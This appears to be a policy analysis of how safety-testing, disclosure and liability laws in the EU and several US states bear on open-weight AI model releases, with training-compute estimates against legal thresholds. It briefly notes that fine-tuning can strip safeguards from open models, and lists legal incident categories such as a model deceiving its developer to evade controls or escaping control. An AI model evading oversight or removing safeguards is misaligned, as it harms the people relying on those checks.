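# How pre-release safety testing and developer liability rules affect open-weight AI releases

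## Open weights, the two kinds of rule, and the ways a developer can respond

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight AI model. Moonshot AI and Z.AI in China publish their leading models this way, as Amazon does in the United States, while Anthropic offers its models only through servers it controls. Two kinds of rule affect the decision to publish. Rules on pre-release evaluation require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or failures before anyone outside the company can use it. Rules on developer liability require the developer to pay for harm that the model causes or helps to cause. Either kind can make a release slower, more expensive or riskier for the developer, which may then publish less, publish later, publish something else, publish from another country, or carry on as before.

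### What a developer gives up by publishing

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a question. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over a vast number of examples, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file of weights and a machine large enough to run it has a working copy of the model. Developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data and much of the code private, so "open source" is the wrong name for most of these models. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by an advocate of openness, none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

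Most people instead use AI models through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the company's servers and receive answers. The weights never leave the company. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes what changes when a company releases them. Users can fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, for far less than the original training cost. They can also run it on their own hardware without sending data to anyone. The developer can no longer see what users do or stop them.

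That last loss has several parts. A company that serves its model through an API can watch for abuse, close accounts and screen requests with separate filtering programs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs the model at home can leave the filters out. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can strip them too, and testing for this has become its own field. The developer also can't take the model back. The paper compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It could not have reversed the release of gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that was an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

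The contrast with closed models is not absolute. Users also bypass closed models' safeguards with prompts, and some companies sell fine-tuning through their APIs, which can have the same effect. The largest open models also need a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that the risk of misuse of the very largest open models comes, for now, mainly from well-resourced actors. But they add that one professional team can remove the safeguards and post the altered copy, which ordinary users then need only download.

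### Benefits and risks

In 2024, NTIA's list of the benefits of open weights included participation in AI development by a wider range of researchers and firms, less market power for a few large developers, and privacy for users who keep their data on their own systems. The risks it listed were misuse, failures of oversight and a lack of clear accountability. It wanted officials to judge marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what closed models and other existing tools already make possible, and it found the evidence too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Two years later, Tse and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, list much the same benefits but discuss misuse and accidents at greater length. They omit loss of control over AI systems from their list of risks because they see no substantial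 evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026), who founded the Drupal software project and supports open weights, says that by July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open model that made catastrophic harm much easier, though he thought one would eventually appear.

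### Who publishes, and how far behind

Most of the capable open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3 from Z.AI, Kimi K3 from Moonshot, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and Qwen3.8 from Alibaba.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far such models trail closed ones by taking each open model's score on an index of general ability and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An Anthropic model had reached 337 points 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot released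 its weights on November 4. They also exclude any models that closed laboratories have built but not released.

Whether the gap is shrinking depends on how it is measured. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for early 2026. By Raschka's method, Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, a lag hardly longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

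Hacking is the AI capability that worries governments most at the moment. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. AISI regards the network comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. A December 8 update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the gap has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. On one of them, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two (Martin,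 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The networks had no active defenders. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers had no safeguards to remove.

Open models do worse on other measures of the same skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives that lag for GLM-5.3. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) describes a British and American test in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. A lag of a few months can be consistent with a gap that large because closed models made unusually large gains in the spring of 2026.

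### Testing, disclosure, approval and liability

Rules that require safety testing differ in who decides whether to release the model afterward. Under a disclosure rule, the developer must publish or report its safety work but makes that decision itself, while under an approval rule a public authority can refuse or halt the release. NTIA was willing to have the government compel audits and disclosures, where appropriate, to gather evidence. It treated restrictions on access as a later step that the evidence might or might not support. Buytaert makes a similar distinction. He wants developers to be accountable for their testing and release decisions, but calls blocking a release "a much stronger step", to be taken only if the model would make catastrophe much easier and the block would meaningfully reduce that danger.

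A disclosure rule takes staff time and money and may embarrass the developer, but the developer still controls the release date. Under an approval rule, the developer may also be refused permission or have to wait an unknown length of time for it. Both kinds of rule weigh more on open-weight models than on closed ones in one respect, because the test before publication is the developer's last chance to change its mind. According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models steers open-weight developers towards safeguards before release and clear documentation, because they can hardly monitor use afterwards.

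Under liability rules, a court decides who pays after harm has happened, and the developer has to estimate the possible cost beforehand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks their models create. Liability would shift more of that cost onto them, but how much more is hard to predict for open-weight models because many parties can contribute to the same harm. One organisation trains the model, a repository such as Hugging Face hosts the file, a second company fine-tunes it, a third builds it into a product, and a user gives the instruction that does the damage. Buytaert would divide responsibility according to what each of them controlled. Casper and colleagues warn that long chains of modification, often across borders, make accountability difficult to establish.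 An open-weight developer might therefore be held liable for uses it could neither see nor stop, a prospect that discourages publication. It might also pay nothing because the blame falls on whoever changed the model last, which could even encourage publication.

Lawmakers often limit such rules to the largest models. They usually measure size by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI's table of models lists 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP (roughly a 5 followed by 24 zeros) for gpt-oss-120b. It lists 6.6 × 10²⁵, about thirteen times as much, for GPT-5, a closed OpenAI model from the same week, though Epoch marks that figure as speculative. Compute is a rough guide to ability at best. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took a little over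 a quarter of the compute of the original GPT-4 but scores far higher on Epoch's index.

### Seven responses

A developer whose model falls under one of these rules can do any of the following.

- It can publish as before and absorb the cost.
- It can test first and publish later. Z.AI did so with GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. As Tse and colleagues describe it, selected security partners tried the model in controlled settings, wider access through the API followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete.
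- It can publish a smaller model, or a filtered one. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and kept GPT-5 closed; Google does the same with its open Gemma and closed Gemini models. Filtering means taking hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite one method that added less than 1% to the training compute, though it also threw out many harmless documents.
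- It can keep the model closed and offer access through an API. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of open weights, took this course with Muse Spark in April 2026.
- It can exclude some countries in the licence, the terms a user accepts on downloading. Licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues recall that Meta's terms prohibited military use and that its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work all the same. A country exclusion may do more to keep the developer out of a foreign court than to keep the weights out of the country.
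- It can move, or release the model from a jurisdiction with lighter rules.
- It can publish nothing.

Deterrence means that a rule leads a developer to publish nothing when it would otherwise have released a model. Displacement means that the release still happens, but later, from elsewhere, under a narrower licence or as a smaller model. Keeping the model closed falls between the two, because the public can still use the model but researchers and companies that need the weights can't get them.

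It is hard to tell whether a rule caused a missing or altered release, because companies also make these choices for ordinary business reasons. A free model earns nothing directly, and Hedlin mentions that some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise capital because of this. A firm might keep its flagship model closed and publish a smaller one even in a country with no AI law. To attribute the decision to a rule, one has to know what the developer would have published without it.

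Even a short delay can matter when open models trail by only a few months. If Moonshot had held back the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for another two months of testing, its lag at release would have roughly doubled, from 64 days to about 125. Users can download a Chinese model if an American company withholds its own. Hedlin's case against an American ban on open weights rests largely on this. It is also the reason for the second half of Buytaert's test, since a block that only sends people to another country or download site moves the danger along with the release.

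## What the laws in force require of an open-weight developer

The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) already require developers of the largest AI models to address dangerous capabilities. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. None of the four laws requires a developer to seek permission before publishing weights. The EU requires safety testing, though developers can keep the results from the public. The three states let developers choose their tests but require them to publish an account of their safety work. Only the EU can require a developer to withdraw a model, and withdrawal is much less effective once people have downloaded the weights.

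### The EU's duties and its exemption for open models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. These rules bind the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, even if it is based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A Chinese developer that offers its weights in Europe therefore has the same duties as a French one. The basic duties begin at 10²³ FLOP of training compute, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

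The European Commission's text of *Article 53* lists four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

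A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the training summary. The licence has to let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider has to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Not every open-weight model meets these conditions. For example, the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only research and licences that require companies with very many users to get separate permission. The Act keeps the copyright and training-data duties because, according to *Recital 104* in its explanatory preamble, published weights don't necessarily reveal much about the data behind them. Mozilla's survey of open releases supports this.

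These articles do not require providers of smaller open models to test for dangerous capabilities, but providers of closed models of the same size must at least document the testing they did.

### When a model poses systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models that count as posing systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day or others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes this risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about half that much. According to Recital 104, an open licence and published weights are not enough to excuse the provider of a systemic-risk model from its duties.

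*Article 55* adds a duty to test. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, and must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. CSIS points out that the Act lets the provider do the evaluation itself. The Act sets no passing score, and the results go to the authorities rather than the public.

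These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force six days before enforcement began. It did not change the duties of general-purpose model providers. It mainly delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, by 12 or 16 months, and it also prohibited two more practices. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* concludes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, and the Commission's consolidated text shows no change to the articles on open models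 or on withdrawal.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office can first open a dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can accept a binding commitment to reduce the risk instead. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request.

A developer can publish a model without waiting for anyone's approval. But a provider must notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk within two weeks of the model meeting the Act's threshold or the provider knowing that it will. If training ends well before release, the Commission could learn of an open-weight model, and object to it, while the developer still has the only copy.

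### California's disclosure law and the two that followed

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

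*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding on a release. By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments under the framework and their results. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish a shorter report, mainly on the model's intended uses and restrictions, but the Act sets no fine for failing to publish it.

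SB 53 requires testing only indirectly. The developer must assess its models as its own framework promises, but the state prescribes no test and no passing score. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that companies design the safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims. According to CSIS, legislators added compulsory third-party evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final text.

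SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits published weights at least as well as an API. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can have its weights tested before it has to produce a report. The law does adjust to open weights in one place. The developer's framework must explain how the company protects "unreleased" weights from theft and tampering, a duty that no longer covers weights once they are published.

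The law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The law excludes the risk from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore use this exception for information found in a library, but not for information available only from another company's open model. NTIA's test of marginal risk, by contrast, would have compared an open model with other models as well as with older tools.

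California can't refuse a release, but a company's own framework can make one illegal. The Act penalises a large developer that fails to follow its framework, so if the framework says the developer will not publish the weights of any model above a certain level of biological capability, publishing such a model would break the law. The developer could change the framework first, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that expects to publish weights therefore has a reason to avoid promises it could keep only with a closed model, such as monitoring every user.

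The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments, and the final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such prohibition. Its requirements for a framework and transparency report follow SB 53 almost word for word, but it requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. These incidents include catastrophic harm and deaths caused by a model escaping control.

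The RAISE Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws, classifies the statement as ownership and business information. The requirement resembles a licence, but the Act gives the regulator no power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The regulator can consider further reporting and publication requirements when it writes the detailed rules.

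Two other clauses in the RAISE Act could matter to open-weight developers. The first applies the Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A closed developer can try to refuse customers there, but anyone in New York can download and run published weights. The second preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for a catastrophic harm. A developer would have more use for that argument if outsiders had altered its model than if it had kept the model on its own servers.

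Illinois added the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. The governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Large developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027. From January 2028, they must also publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor must have access to unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

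The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements. The auditor doesn't certify that a model is safe to publish, so even a damning audit would not delay a release. The Illinois law's definition of deployment also excludes sharing a model mainly for research. A developer might use this exception to give weights to selected laboratories without a transparency report, but a public download would be hard to present as mainly for research.

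In all three states, only the attorney general can sue over safety and disclosure failures. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and allow $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum for a company with €500 million in turnover is €15 million, or 3%. Fines for several violations could add up, but the state fines alone are unlikely to deter a large company from releasing a model.

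### What a developer can still do after publication

An open-weight developer can meet all the requirements these laws impose before publication. It still has sole control of the model, so it can test and document it, file statements and submit to audits as a closed developer would. Requirements that apply after publication can be harder to meet, because others then have copies of the model.

Under the state laws, the time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns of it. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of them requires a developer to investigate what happens on other people's computers, though its framework must describe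 how it identifies incidents. The EU's Article 55 also requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, not only report them.

Some of the incidents that the state laws list make little sense for a published model. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them, that leads to death or injury. An open licence normally authorises both the access and the changes. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but a downloaded copy is already outside both. The remaining incidents are catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries from a model that is out of control, which the developer may well learn about from the news.

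Withdrawal has a similar limit. If the Commission requested it, a developer could take down its own download page, ask Hugging Face to remove copies and stop offering the model through its API. It could not delete the file from users' machines. The states avoid this problem by not giving anyone the power to have a model withdrawn. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. CSIS finds no such requirement in the later bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

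On controls over users, state laws require only that the transparency report list any general restrictions on use, which an open-weight developer can write into its licence. The EU's duty to reduce risks from a model's use is harder for such a developer to meet, because the usual methods, such as input filters and account bans, depend on a server that the developer runs.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models addresses open-weight releases mainly by asking developers to do more beforehand. The Code is voluntary and explains how to comply with the AI Act. Providers that follow it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Under Article 53 and its counterpart for systemic risk, those that don't must show the Commission that they have adequate means of their own. The Code's safety and security chapter calls for safeguards that suit how a developer distributes its model and can withstand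 attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, so a filter on the developer's own API would not be enough. The Code suggests staged access as one safeguard, which can include holding back the weights at first, much as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

The Code also relaxes the duty to protect a model's weights from theft, which ends when the developer publishes them and never applies to a model that is less capable than some other published model. For monitoring after release, the Code accepts indirect methods that an open-weight developer can use, such as reports from users and downstream companies, incident databases and media coverage. Its reporting deadlines depend on severity, and CSIS lists them as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for lesser harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

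The most disputed part of the Code was its requirement that models with systemic risk undergo outside evaluation. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. Industry objected that the requirement went beyond the Act, but CSIS quotes Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, as saying that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for similar models could be valuable to an open-weight developer, because it makes a modest successor to an existing model cheaper to release than a large advance.

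### Should less control mean fewer duties?

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that duties should reflect an actor's "actual knowledge and control", and that the law should not broadly require developers to police what others do with their work. His main example, from outside AI, is a 2025 California law that required operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but the volunteers who maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, may have no central user accounts in which to record an age. Legislators responded with a revised bill that excludes anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence to copy, redistribute and modify it, and Colorado took a similar approach. Slater does not conclude that the law should exempt everything open, noting that open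 systems can incorporate safety testing and documentation, and he wants age rules to apply where a company has the means to carry them out.

The comparison with Linux is limited because a volunteer project without user accounts never had the control that the age law assumed. The developer of a frontier model could keep control by serving the model through an API, but gives it up by publishing the model. If losing control reduced its duties, the developer could avoid them by publishing, while a competitor that kept the ability to monitor users would have more duties. On this view, choosing to give up control should not reduce a developer's duties. The EU's refusal to extend the open-source exemption to models with systemic risk is consistent with this view, though Recital 104 gives only the narrower reason that openness is not a sufficient excuse.

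Supporters of open weights reply that publication moves control to users, who gain privacy and independence, and that a duty no open-weight developer can perform would amount to a ban on open weights. This is a strong objection to a general duty to monitor downloaded copies, but a much weaker one to testing, because before publication the developer has full control of the model and knows more about it than anyone else. Slater's own principle supports strict duties at that stage.

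The main disagreement is over dangers that only a developer with continuing control of the model could contain. If a developer's duties extend only as far as its control, it has met them once it has tested the model and taken reasonable precautions, and responsibility then passes to whoever modifies or deploys the model. If giving up control does not reduce those duties, the fact that nobody can monitor or recall the model is a reason to demand stronger evidence of safety, or to keep the weights closed. The EU's Code is closer to the second position because the safeguards it requires depend on the method of release. The American state laws let each developer make this choice in its own framework.

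### The laws side by side

| Law | Testing and disclosure | Power to stop a release | Treatment of open weights | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models without systemic risk | Documentation for authorities and downstream companies; copyright policy; public training summary | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Qualifying open-source models need only the copyright policy and training summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
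| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The duties above, plus evaluation with adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity; no general duty to publish test results | Same | No exemption; the voluntary Code adapts safeguards to the method of release | Same |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Public framework and summaries of risk assessments; developer chooses the tests; incident reports in 15 days | None | No exemption; security duty covers only unreleased weights | $1 million per violation |
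| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California; incident reports in 72 hours | None on safety grounds, but a large developer must file a disclosure statement | Same as California; applies to models operating in the state | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not filing |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Much the same as New York, plus an annual independent audit of compliance | None on safety grounds, but a large developer must file a disclosure statement | Same as California; sharing mainly for research is not deployment | Same as New York |

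## How many open-weight models each compute threshold covers

Nearly every well-known open-weight model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, which is the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. Far fewer have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and an open model can now be among the best available while falling well short of it. None of the leading open models with published compute figures reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the three state laws.

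### How to estimate training compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. When a model predicts the next token during training, each parameter in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each. This gives the standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

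The word "active" matters because most large open models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 per token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has no such division. It uses all 405 billion parameters on every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

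6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a little over a third of the American one. DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later, has 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's compute. For a leading open model of 2026, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives both figures. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

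6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The formula puts V4-Pro 3% below the EU threshold, a margin too small to be sure the model is under it. The formula leaves out some of the compute used to process long texts and all compute used after pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding and combined them into one. If that took more than about 3% of the compute used in pre-training, and if the EU counts it, V4-Pro is above the threshold.

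Without a token count for Kimi K3, the formula can only show how much training data would put the model over each threshold. With 104 billion active parameters, it would cross 10²⁵ FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained its predecessor on 15.5 trillion, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's technical report. The same amount of data would leave Kimi K3 just short of the threshold, while V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take it to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K3 is therefore probably above 10²⁵, unless Moonshot used hardly more data than before. To reach 10²⁶, it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro.

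### When the developer publishes too little

Outsiders can also estimate compute from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations if it runs at full speed for a week. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 chips a week, and 10²³ would take about 530. Real training runs use chips well below full speed, so outsiders must also guess how efficiently the chips ran.

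If neither the data nor the hardware is public, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, because models trained with more compute tend to do better. It tried this on models whose compute it already knew and was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵.

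Estimates in Epoch AI's database therefore carry confidence labels. Epoch defines "confident" as meaning that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 30. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b is labeled "confident", but the upper end of its range is still above 10²⁵ FLOP. The uncertainty is usually much smaller for models with published parameter and token counts. Tramel, who keeps a tracker of training data, lists 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. With these counts, the formula gives 4.75 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch's figure of 4.8 × 10²⁴.

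The table applies the three thresholds to ten open-weight models. One of these models, the smallest in the *K2-Horizon* (2026) family, is meant for devices with little memory.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Above 10²³ | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI | Yes | No | No |
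| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI | Yes | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴, pre-training only | Formula | Yes | Too close to call | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Unknown | Token count unknown | Yes | Probably | Very unlikely |
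| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Unknown | Token count unknown | Yes | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | November 2026 | About 3 × 10²² | Formula | No | No | No |

Epoch AI lists 33 models, as of mid-2025, that were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At least four of them, or about one in eight, have downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2, and Grok-2, whose weights xAI published a year after launching the model. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models, open and closed, also exceed the threshold.

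### Close to the frontier, below the line

Some models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP outperformed models trained with far more compute. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145, while Grok 3, a closed xAI model released nine months earlier, scores 139. Grok 3 took an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 80 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. Even if the compute estimate for one of the models is off by a factor of ten, Grok 3 took at least about eight times as much. Grok 3 exceeds all three thresholds, while Kimi K2 Thinking exceeds only the lowest.

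Training compute has remained an imperfect guide to ability in 2026. DeepSeek assessed V4-Pro as three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. The company then built V4.1-Flash, which uses 8 or 16 billion active parameters, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new model performed about as well as V4-Pro in tests before either had any post-training. Even with 16 billion active parameters, V4.1-Flash would have needed more than 100 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Artificial Analysis' ranking of open models with more than 150 billion parameters, *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较*, has a later version of V4.1-Flash at the top alongside Kimi K3.1 Pro.

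So many open models may fall just under a legal threshold because their developers are short of computing power and have to be efficient regardless of the law. Developers could also be keeping models small to avoid the EU's duties, but there is better evidence for the compute shortage. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese open-weight developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined.

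If Kimi K3 did cross 10²⁵, it is also evidence against the idea that developers deliberately stay below the threshold. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (genaiassembling) summarises Moonshot's argument in the report that open developers have worked hard on post-training but have barely increased the scale of pre-training, and that the gap with closed models will widen unless they do both. Kimi K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as Kimi K2. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) uses a preliminary version of Epoch's index to place it roughly four to five months behind the American frontier. Moonshot evidently thought the extra size was worthwhile, and the EU's rules did not stop it. If other open developers follow, more of their models will cross the EU's threshold.

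### The forecast for 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models, open and closed, will exceed each compute threshold. The forecast starts with 296 models that Epoch recorded from 2017 to 2023 and has three steps.

Kumar and Manning first projected the total computing power devoted to AI. One earlier analysis implied that it would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, and the historical record implied a factor of 6.3. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produced a central rate of 4.1. They then assumed that 40% of this computing power would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years, with the rest going to experiments and to running models for users.

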